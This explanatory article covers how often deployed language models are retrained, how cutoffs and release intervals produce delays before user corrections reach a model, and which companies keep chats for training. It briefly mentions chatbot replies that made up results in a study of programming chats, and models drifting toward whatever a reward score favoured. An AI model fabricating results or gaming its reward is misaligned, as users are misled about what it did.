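# How often deployed language models are retrained, and how user conversations feed into training

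## Frozen weights, training stages and the two ways a model can adapt

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the coding assistants that programmers use all run on such models. The developer normally leaves a model unchanged after releasing it, so what people type into a chatbot does not alter the model at the time. Some of it may alter a later model, because developers keep certain conversations and train on a selection of them. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake may therefore wait weeks or months for a model that has learned from the correction, and such a model may never come.

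### What the weights are

Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers also called parameters. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as these numbers together with the code that interprets and uses them. When a user sends a message, the code splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The code doesn't change the weights at any point in this process.

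In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that the company served its Claude 3 models from tens of thousands of identical servers, all loading the same file, which never changed. Since all users shared that file, nobody could alter it for one customer without altering it for the rest.

During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A model version is a checkpoint that the developer releases under its own name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that any updated version gets a new name. This policy does not cover the surrounding system, such as the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the rules for picking tokens, and Anthropic warns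 that changes there can produce small differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. A few of its older short names also point to whichever dated version is most recent. A change in an assistant's behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has been retrained.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers produce the weights in stages, and each stage starts from a checkpoint that an earlier one left behind.

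Pre-training comes first and is the largest. The input is text in enormous quantity; Willison, simplifying, speaks of several terabytes and months of computing. OpenAI illustrates the task with a gap to fill: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training the model's guesses are close to random. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 5 per cent, and "right" is what the source text has. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability: −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. At a probability of 50 per cent the error would be only 0.69. The training program works out, for every weight, which way a slight change would reduce the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

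new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the error averaged over a batch of text, ∂L/∂w is the slope of that error with respect to the weight, and η is the step size. "Around" or "back" could also fill the gap, so the model learns to spread probability over several continuations rather than pick a single right answer. A model that has only been pre-trained can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does nothing else. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as in an exam paper.

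Fine-tuning continues training from this checkpoint on a much smaller collection of requests, each paired with a good answer that people have written or selected. The arithmetic is much the same as before. The resulting model responds to requests as an assistant would.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own replies, so it doesn't need example answers. It starts with the fine-tuned checkpoint, a set of requests and a way of scoring replies; the score is the reward signal. In a programming task, for example, the model writes several attempts, and a test program runs them and scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. In symbols, it raises the expected value of r(x, y), where x is the request, y is the model's reply and r is the score. Where no test exists, the score can be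 derived from people's choices between two replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The trained model tends towards whatever the score rewarded, whether or not the score measured the right thing.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training. Both change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so a developer cannot simply remove their effects afterwards, and a change to the model's manners can also disturb its competence. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues against seeing post-training as a layer of manners over a neutral core. Anthropic (2026) describes the same sequence for the three Claude 5.5 models it released in September and October 2026: pre-training on large and diverse datasets, then "substantial post-training". Its list of training data includes user data, and data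 settings determine much of what may be included.

### Cutoffs, release intervals and feedback delays

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Its weights contain no information about later events, and the public first gets the model some time after the cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in autumn 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's entry in the catalogue of Amazon's cloud service, gives a launch date there of 8 September, 131 days later.

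Even a model's stated cutoff can overstate how recent its knowledge is. Anthropic has published two dates for some of its models, and Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explains the difference using Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ran through July 2025 but whose knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. A likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. A library function that changed in the spring of 2025 would have appeared in that data far more often in its old form than in its new one.

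A new release does not always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A developer can therefore release several versions in a row, each with different behaviour, without changing the cutoff. It is unclear from the list whether the three models share a pre-training run.

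The release interval is the time between one released version of a model line and the next. The feedback delay is the time from a user's conversation to the release of a model whose weights reflect it. For example, if a developer releases versions on 1 May and 1 July and stops adding new conversations to the training data a month before each release, a correction typed on 31 March is included in the May version, 31 days later. A correction typed on 2 April is not included until the July version, 90 days later, although the release interval is about two months in both cases. In general, if R is the release interval and L is the time from closing the data to release, the feedback delay is between L and L + R for a conversation that enters training at the first opportunity. More frequent releases shorten R but may leave L unchanged. If the developer never trains on the conversation, the correction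 won't enter the weights through later releases.

### What becomes of one correction

SciPy and NumPy are free Python libraries for scientific computing. SciPy's maintainers removed the function scipy.histogram from the library's main namespace and advised people to call numpy.histogram directly. The training data of 2026 models very probably covers this change, but suppose it came after the assistant's training cutoff. A user asks for a histogram, the assistant writes code that calls scipy.histogram, and the program stops with an error. The user replies that the function is gone and tells the assistant to use numpy.histogram.

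After a correction, the assistant's next attempt will most likely be right. With every new message, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the correction, and the extra text shifts the probabilities of what comes next. This is called in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour that comes from text in the model's input while the weights stay the same. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how it might work. It shows that a transformer, the design behind most language models, produces the same result from a prompt with context as it would from the prompt alone with slightly different weights. The context acts like a small edit to the weights that lasts only as long as the text is there.

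*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependable this is in almost the same situation. Eleven models were each asked for code that used functions affected by 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, later than the models' cutoffs. With only a short description of the change, the models adopted it in 74.64 per cent of their outputs, and only 42.55 per cent of those outputs ran. Full documentation in the prompt raised the figures to 92.87 and 66.36 per cent. When a function had been withdrawn and a replacement recommended, as in the histogram case, adoption averaged about 59 per cent across the eleven models with the short description and about 95 per cent with documentation.

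Those numbers probably understate what a current assistant can do. Most of the models were small, and all date from 2023 or soon after. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the set, switched to the replacement function in 89 per cent of cases with only the short description and in every case with documentation. But newer models still have the weakness to some degree. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial reasoning models on patterns that existed only in the prompt, and even the best model could not use them reliably. Following a one-line correction about a renamed function is a much easier task.

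The next day, the user opens a new chat and asks for another histogram. The weights have not changed and the correction is no longer in the text the model reads, so it suggests scipy.histogram again. A colleague who asks the same question gets the same obsolete function. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT sessions to "train" a better bot, which he calls a waste of time. The user can avoid the repeated error by pasting the correction in again, or the product can add it from stored notes. In the second case, the application stores the notes, and the model remains unchanged until somebody retrains it (University of Sydney, 2025).

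Some months later, the developer releases a new version. It may have the same cutoff as the old one, in which case nothing in its pre-training data mentions the change. Its cutoff may instead fall after the change, so that its data includes the library's new documentation and other people's updated code. The developer may also have kept the user's conversation and trained on it. If the new version writes numpy.histogram unprompted, the user cannot tell which of these sources it learned this from. For a popular library, the public documentation is more likely, since one chat is very small in comparison. The conversation would be a more likely source if the correction concerned something that nobody discusses in public.

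A new release can also retain the old behavior, even when its training data includes more recent text. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a paper on outdated library functions in code models, traces the problem to training collections that mix code for old and new versions of a library. Training on more recent text adds examples of the new function without removing the old ones, and the model may go on recommending whichever version appeared most often in its training data.

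A change in the weights reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who never had the problem, and it works without a reminder in the prompt. Mistakes in the weights spread just as widely. If the user had been wrong about the histogram function, the damage would have ended with the chat, but a false lesson in the weights would reach every customer and remain until a later version corrected it. Some researchers want a faster way to update the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), for example, proposes a way for a model to keep learning after release.

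### The belief that chatbots learn live

A chatbot does not learn from each conversation as a person would, though many people assume it does. Willison thinks this is so unintuitive because the software imitates a conversational partner, and human partners remember what they are told.

Few studies measure the belief directly, but chat logs show signs of it. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python from a public collection of 2023 and 2024 chats. The chatbot had no web access, no tools and no memory of earlier sessions. In 450 conversations, about 4 per cent, the user asked for something that required an ability the chatbot lacked. Memory between sessions was one of the eight kinds of ability they counted. They caution that a request is only indirect evidence of a belief,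 since people also try things out to see what happens. The chatbot's replies did little to correct any misunderstanding. They rarely included an explicit refusal, and some made up a result.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes interview participants who pictured a chatbot's memory feature as an extension of its core training data. Others were sure that nothing could outlast a single chat, which is also wrong for a product that stores notes. Lin treats the belief that a model remembers everything about its users and the belief that it remembers nothing as halves of one misconception, and recommends asking whether a given product keeps information in the weights, in the text of the current conversation, or in a separate store.

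Companies do not always describe this clearly. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. This is true of the product over successive versions, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the chatbot learns while they type.

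## From one release to the next: the stages, their lengths and the delay they cause

A user's correction reaches the weights, if at all, through a later release, and the wait depends on what the developer does between releases. The stages OpenAI lists include preparing training data, pre-training, post-training, and evaluation and improvement that continue after deployment, but it doesn't say how long they take. Few developers do, so most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from release dates, stated knowledge cutoffs and occasional remarks by executives.

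### The work between two releases

The developer first decides what the model will learn from. OpenAI combines public web pages, data from partner companies, and material from users, human trainers and its own researchers. It filters out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that gather personal information, removes duplicates, and adds some text written by its own models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which assesses how much the company discloses, quotes a similar list for Claude 4: public internet data as of March 2025, data from contractors and other third parties, text that Anthropic generated, and data from users who had opted in.

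Developers need web text for pre-training, but they can collect conversations for post-training months later and still use them in the same version of the model. The knowledge cutoff mostly reflects the web text, so it is an imperfect guide to how recent the newest conversations in the training data are.

Once it has the text, the developer either pre-trains a new base model (the checkpoint that post-training starts from) or reuses one it already has. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published unusually complete figures for the computing time used to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 graphics processors. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took about two and a half more days. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to two and a half hours on the whole cluster. These figures cover the final runs but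 not earlier research and trial experiments. Post-training very likely takes a bigger share of computing time today, because the use of reinforcement learning has grown considerably since then.

During post-training, people collect examples and judgements, train a candidate model, test it, find out what got worse and try again. OpenAI said in March 2023 that it had spent six months aligning GPT-4 before release. Versions of GPT-5 have followed one another much faster, so either the work now takes less time or OpenAI runs several rounds of it at once, and probably both are true. Testing overlaps with post-training and continues after it, and a safety review or a pause in training can add weeks.

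Companies also release models in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. According to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*, Business and Pro customers started getting it a day later, and Plus subscribers a few hours after them. AWS added it on 8 September. On 7 October, 34 days after the first release, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT "for everyone". GPT-5.5 was released in a different order. Quartz (2026) reported that paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, got the model first, while outside developers had to wait because serving them required "different safeguards". A correction in a new model can therefore reach some customers weeks before others.

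Some customers wait far longer because they stay on an old version. OpenAI removes old models from ChatGPT fairly quickly. It withdrew GPT-5.1 there on 11 March 2026, four months after releasing it, and moved existing conversations to newer models (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Old models can stay available longer in the API, the service through which other companies' software calls the models. endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support, lists 11 December 2026 as the day GPT-5 stops working in the API, sixteen months after its release. A company that keeps its product on GPT-5 until then gets none of the later corrections.

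A developer can also withdraw a release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was supposed to improve the length of replies, but OpenAI's monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags.

### New bases, new post-training and refreshes

Many releases skip the longest stage, pre-training a base model from scratch. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 without doing so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the two bases are more than a year apart. Yet GPT-5.4 has a stated knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, more than three weeks after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI may have continued pre-training an older checkpoint on newer text, which takes less compute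 than starting again. This is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't usually disclose which versions share a base.

Anthropic discloses slightly more about Claude Opus 5. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, lists "model dependencies" as "Not applicable". This suggests that Anthropic did not make Opus 5 by modifying a model it had already released, though it could still have started from an unreleased checkpoint.

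A new round of post-training on an existing base can change a model's tone, its refusals and its skill at particular tasks without adding much knowledge of recent events. GPT-5.1 may be an example, because 9to5Mac says it promises warmer, more natural answers, and post-training can produce that kind of change. Developers can also reuse a training method on another model. OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra, and says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained them "with similar methods".

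A refresh is a still smaller update, in which the developer adjusts a model but keeps its name. On 28 May 2026, 35 days after the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the version for everyday chat, in both ChatGPT and the API. It said the new version's replies were more natural and easier to read, and that fewer were too long or heavy with bullet points. OpenAI did not explain how it made the change, but a short round of post-training seems most likely.

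Other changes need no training. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. Around the same time, it adjusted how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem before answering. It accidentally lowered one setting in the process and corrected this on 4 February.

It is hard to work out a feedback delay from a list of updates, as GPT-5.3 Instant shows. OpenAI released it on 3 March 2026 and said that it "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Thirteen days later the company updated it to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". If complaints about the March version prompted the update, some users waited less than two weeks for a fix, but OpenAI doesn't say that they did. The company may also have acted on feedback without training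 on conversations. Staff may have read complaints and then written new training examples or changed the model's instructions. This is quicker than waiting for stored chats to be used in a training run, and it works best for a complaint that thousands of people share. Staff are unlikely to do it for one user's correction about one software library.

### How often new versions appear

The dates for the OpenAI models in the table come from endoflife.date. OpenAI's index of releases has the same dates for the two models from July and September 2026, and its release notes confirm the dates for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and the date for Fable 5.2 comes from its *Announcements*. The dates for the two Meta releases come from The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*.

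| Model | Released | Time since the previous one | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | ChatGPT's new default, with automatic switching between quick answers and longer reasoning |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 days | Warmer, more natural answers |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 days | Professional work |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 days | A specialised coding model |
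| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 days | A general model with GPT-5.3-Codex's coding skills |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 days | A new base, according to The Next Web |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 days | The standard tier of a family of three |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 days | A new and more expensive top tier |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 days | An update to Astra |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | | Demanding reasoning and long tasks |
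| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 days | An update to Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | | The first model from Meta's reorganised AI group |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October 2026 | about 6 months | Harder tasks, including advanced coding |

GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, and the seven intervals between releases in that period average 56 days. This average doesn't represent a regular schedule, since the intervals range from 28 to 97 days and the models are of different kinds. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, the average rises to 65 days.

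The direct successor to GPT-5.6 Sol was GPT-6 Sol rather than GPT-6 Astra, which belongs to a more expensive line. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra and $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September, 75 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol followed seven days later, and GPT-6.2 Sol 49 days after that. OpenAI is very unlikely to have started GPT-6.1 Sol after seeing how customers used GPT-6 Sol. The two were more likely separate projects that finished a week apart.

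The exact days are also somewhat uncertain. The site endoflife.date lists GPT-5.5 as available in the API from 23 April, but Quartz reported at the launch that API access was still to come. 23 April is the date of the announcement and of the model's official snapshot, and some customers got access later.

Anthropic runs several model lines in parallel, so it releases new models more often than it updates any one line. In nine weeks of the summer of 2026, it released a Sonnet, an Opus and a Fable model, beginning with Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). Someone who used only Fable got one new model in that time.

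### From the knowledge cutoff to the release

The gap between a model's stated knowledge cutoff and its release shows roughly how long the stages after data collection take. The OpenAI cutoffs below come from the company's model pages for *GPT-5.4*, *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.6 Sol* and Astra. Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, so its gaps are ranges.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Gap in days |
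|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 186 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 143 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 to 92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 132 to 161 |

OpenAI's gap between cutoff and release averages about 150 days over the four models, and it is 60 days shorter for the last than for the first. Fable 5.1 came out two to three months after its cutoff. Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff, according to Anthropic's later table of models, so its gap is 69 days longer. Anthropic probably released this second version without collecting new web text for it, so the longer gap doesn't mean the company got slower.

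Model releases are commonly closer together than training cutoffs. OpenAI's four cutoffs are on average 81 days apart, while the releases of the same models are 61 days apart. The difference is larger at Anthropic, where fourteen Claude models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2, share five cutoffs: July and August 2025, and January, May and June 2026. These dates come from two editions of Anthropic's help page, its *Models overview* and, for Opus 5, the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. They amount to a new cutoff a little under every three months, about the same pace as OpenAI's. The cutoffs of Anthropic's earlier models advanced a bit more slowly, from April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to March 2025 for Claude 4, with two other dates in between.

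Stated cutoffs can be wrong, or at least inconsistent. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the forum user dmarkin pointed out that GPT-5.4's built-in instructions gave its cutoff as June 2024, more than a year before the August 2025 date in the documentation. Another user in the discussion reported that the model could give news up to June 2025 with web search off. That rules out the earlier date, and it fits the later one if the model has little information about the last few months before its cutoff.

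Developers sometimes describe the whole process as much longer. When Anthropic extended how long it may keep consumer conversations, in August 2025, it said that the models being released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. OpenAI likewise describes Astra as the product of years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

A new conversation can reach a released model much sooner than those periods suggest, if it arrives while the developer is still adding data. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 with web data from as late as March, so it was still adding text about two months before release to a project that may have started in 2023. The long figure must include research, experiments and preparation that came well before the final data. It indicates how old the oldest material in a model could be.

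### The average feedback delay

L is again the time from closing the training data to release. Call T the time between one closing and the next. If conversations come in evenly, the average wait for a closing is T/2, and then every one of them waits L:

average feedback delay = T/2 + L

If every OpenAI release in the table up to Astra had fresh conversation data, T would be 56 days. Assuming L = 90 days, the average delay would be 56/2 + 90 = 118 days, and individual users would wait between 90 and 146 days.

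The 90 days is an assumption, because no developer in the tables publishes the date when it stops adding conversations. If conversations had the same cutoff date as web text, OpenAI's recent figures (T of about 81 days and L of about 150) would give an average delay of about 190 days. Conversations for post-training can probably be added later than web text, and for a small refresh L might be only a few weeks.

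L affects the average delay much more than T does. Halving T from 56 days to 28 shortens the average by 14 days, while halving L shortens it by 45. A company that doubles its number of releases therefore makes corrections take effect only modestly sooner, unless it also trains and tests faster.

Irregular timing makes the average wait slightly longer, because more conversations fall into long intervals than short ones, and those conversations wait longest. For unequal intervals, the average wait for a closing is the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice the sum of the intervals. For the seven OpenAI intervals, from 97 days down to 28, this is 25,636 ÷ 784, or about 33 days, compared with 28 days if the intervals were equal. The feedback delay therefore rises from 118 days to 123.

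### Working on several versions at once

Developers start work on new versions before finishing earlier ones. Otherwise, a developer with L = 90 could not release something every 56 days. When Axios asked about the speed of releases at the launch of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's Fidji Simo answered, "We work on multiple iterations of models at a time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*. As Meta released Muse Wonder, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the company was "already working on the next step up", according to The Irish Times.

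On average, L/T versions are between data closing and release at any one time, which is 1.6 when L is 90 days and T is 56. Closing the data every 30 days instead of every 56 would reduce the average delay from 118 days to 105, but the developer would need three versions in progress at a time and enough people and computers to work on them. Adding more versions cannot bring the average delay below 90 days, because each version still needs its own training and testing.

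Overlap has another drawback when one correction depends on seeing the previous one in use. Suppose users complain that a chatbot's answers are too long, so the developer trains the next version to be brief. If the brief answers leave out warnings people needed, nobody can report this until that version is released.

Suppose the developer closes its data on days 0, 56 and 112 and releases the resulting versions on days 90, 146 and 202. The brief version comes out on day 90, and users start complaining about missing warnings. The day 146 release can't fix this, because its data closed on day 56, before the complaints began. The complaints go into the data that closes on day 112, so the fix arrives on day 202, which is 112 days after the problem appeared.

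OpenAI's stated cutoffs follow the same pattern. The web data for GPT-5.6 Sol ends on 16 February 2026, before the public had used either of the two preceding models, GPT-5.4 (released on 5 March) and GPT-5.5 (23 April). GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is one week after GPT-5.5's release, so its data can include only the first week of reactions to that model. OpenAI may well have added later material in post-training, but that material could affect only the later stages of training.

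When each correction depends on the one before, the delays add up. Two rounds take 2 × (T/2 + L) on average, or 236 days with the figures above, and three take 354. In a year the developer would put out six or seven releases and complete about three rounds. Doubling the number of releases without changing L would add less than half a round a year.

### Why developers don't retrain more often

Each update costs money for computing, staff and testing, but the longer a developer waits, the older the model its customers are using. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how a developer could balance the two.

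Let an update cost C. Suppose that an out-of-date model costs the developer nothing on the day of an update and that the cost then grows by a dollars a day, every day. After t days, staleness costs a × t per day. With a = $20,000 that comes to $20,000 on the first day and $1 million a day by day 50, in the form of customers who leave, complaints and extra work. Over an interval of T days the staleness adds up to aT²/2. Adding the update and dividing by T gives the average cost per day:

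cost per day = C/T + aT/2

A longer interval lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at −C/T² + a/2 = 0, which gives

best interval = √(2C/a)

If an update costs $50 million and a is $20,000, the best interval, √(2C/a), is about 71 days. The company then spends roughly $0.7 million a day on updates and loses the same amount to staleness, for a total of $1.41 million a day. Weekly updates would cost over $7 million a day, nearly all of it for training. Updating every 140 days would cost about $1.76 million a day.

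The curve is quite flat near the best interval. Updating every 56 days instead of every 71 adds less than 3 per cent to the cost, so a developer could bring a release forward to answer a competitor, or delay it for more testing, and lose little. This could explain the irregular dates in the table above, although many other explanations are possible.

If the update cost a hundred times less, $500,000, the best interval would fall by a factor of ten, to about 7 days, because the interval varies with the square root of the cost. This helps explain why developers have reason to build new base models rarely, redo post-training more often and refresh a chat model's style in between. At the cheap end, at least one coding product has received new weights as often as every five hours.

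The calculation so far has assumed that a model is fully up to date on the day of its release, but its data is already L days old by then, which adds a × L to each day's cost. With L = 90, that is $1.8 million, more than updates and waiting cost together at the best interval. This doesn't change the best interval, because the developer pays it whatever T is. But on these invented figures, getting from data to release faster would be worth more than any change to how often the company releases.

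A real developer has more to weigh. Staleness grows unevenly, so a model can be fine for months and then go wrong overnight when a popular library changes. Web search and stored notes hide some of this staleness. A new base may be cheaper to run than the old one, in which case savings on each request recover part of its cost. Developers also release models for reasons that have little to do with freshness, such as a better training method or a rival's launch. But each update can break things that worked before, and business customers have to recheck their own products against it. C doesn't include either of these effects unless someone adds it.

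The last two may matter a good deal for small updates. OpenAI released dated refreshes of its Instant models on 10 February, 16 March and 28 May 2026. A change of style must take far less computing than a new base model, so if computing were the main constraint, such refreshes could come much more often. Checking a new version probably takes about as much care even when the change is small.

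## Which conversations are kept for training

A developer can train on a conversation only if it still has a copy and its own terms allow the use. Under default settings, OpenAI may train on conversations from a personal ChatGPT account but not on those from an employer's account. Under those defaults, whether OpenAI could train on a correction like the one from the user who told an assistant that scipy.histogram no longer existed would depend on which account she used.

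### Account types and defaults

OpenAI excludes ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces from training unless the organisation chooses to share its data. The same applies to the API. If a bank builds its customer assistant on a GPT model, customers' chats go through the bank's API account, so OpenAI doesn't train on them by default. Programmers who use Codex, or Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, count as consumers if they use it through a personal plan.

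The table compares the six companies' terms, as stated on their own pages. Anthropic's terms come from its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, and Google's come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft covers its Copilot chatbot in a set of questions and answers. Meta describes its training data on one page and the data from its AI app on another. The answers xAI (2025) published for users of its chatbot, Grok, date from May 2025, so they are the most likely to be out of date.

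| Company | Are consumer chats used by default? | Way to opt out | How long the company keeps chats | Business and API customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Data controls in the settings, or Temporary Chat | In the history until the user clears them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Not used unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it; new users choose at sign-up | Turn off "Help improve our AI models" | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Outside the consumer training terms |
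| Google | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed; 72 hours with the setting off | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
| Microsoft | Yes, for signed-in adults in most countries | Copilot's model-training setting | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner | Organisational accounts excluded |
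| Meta | Yes | None listed | No fixed period; Meta keeps service data from its AI app for as long as it needs it | Not stated |
| xAI | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Turn off "Improve the model", or use Private Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Not used |

Keep Activity is on by default, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026), though Google doesn't spell this out in its notice. Engadget also reports that the social network X enrols every account in Grok training by default. Meta's users in the United States cannot opt out, while people in the UK and the EU can object through a form. US users can delete their chats with Meta AI, and Meta said that it would not use deleted content for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

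Microsoft lists the most exclusions. It doesn't train on chats from under-18s, signed-out users, or users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), which announced the policy, also excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice", but no country there is on the current list. At xAI, by contrast, users without an account have no way to opt out in some regions outside the EU and the UK.

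King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford had found much the same pattern a year earlier. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers, using a scheme for classifying data collection and use that they based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The data could include health and biometric information and uploaded files. Four of the six also appeared to include children's chats, according to King. These policies set out what the companies permit themselves to do, and the companies may do less. King and colleagues also complain that the policies often leave out essential information.

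### What an opt-out does and doesn't stop

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all say that opting out applies to new or future conversations. Microsoft used to promise more, saying in November 2024 that opting out would also exclude a user's past data, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024).

When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but it doesn't remove them from runs that have already begun or from models it has already trained. Engadget's blanket warning that old chats can still be used after an opt-out is therefore too strong for Claude.

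The main exception to an opt-out is feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI says it may train on the entire conversation, including any correction the user made. Google collects the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with the feedback and can keep them for up to three years. xAI may also train on feedback from people who have opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

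Anthropic makes another exception for safety. If its automated checks flag a conversation, it may use the text to train the models that detect harmful content, whatever the user's setting. That could improve the filters around Claude, but it wouldn't improve Claude's answer to a question about histograms.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). On 28 August, the company announced that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow this training. It later moved the new policy's start date from 28 September to 8 October. After that date, existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude.

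If a user agrees, Anthropic may train on new chats and coding sessions, and on old ones that the user resumes. It keeps these for five years. If the user refuses, the previous 30-day retention limit still applies. Anthropic won't use deleted conversations for future training.

Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting. Her description is probably the better guide to how much data the company gets, since people tend to keep default settings.

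### What retention does to learning

A conversation can influence a model only if the developer still has it when gathering data for a training run. Suppose a developer gathers whatever logs exist on 1 March and again on 21 May, and deletes every log after 30 days. A correction from 10 April would be deleted on 10 May, before the second collection, but one from 25 April would be included.

If T is the number of days between closings, as before, and D is the number of days the developer keeps a log, the share of conversations still available at a closing is D/T when D is less than T. Here that is 30/81, or 37 per cent. The developer would lose almost two-thirds of its users' corrections only because of when people typed them.

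When D is longer than T, a log is available at D/T closings on average. If T is 81 days, a log kept for 18 months would be available at about seven closings, and one kept for five years at 22 or 23. The 81 days are the average gap between OpenAI's recent stated cutoffs, used here only as a plausible interval. The real interval for conversations could be much shorter. Meta, for instance, says it adds new data, including people's interactions with its AI, on a rolling basis.

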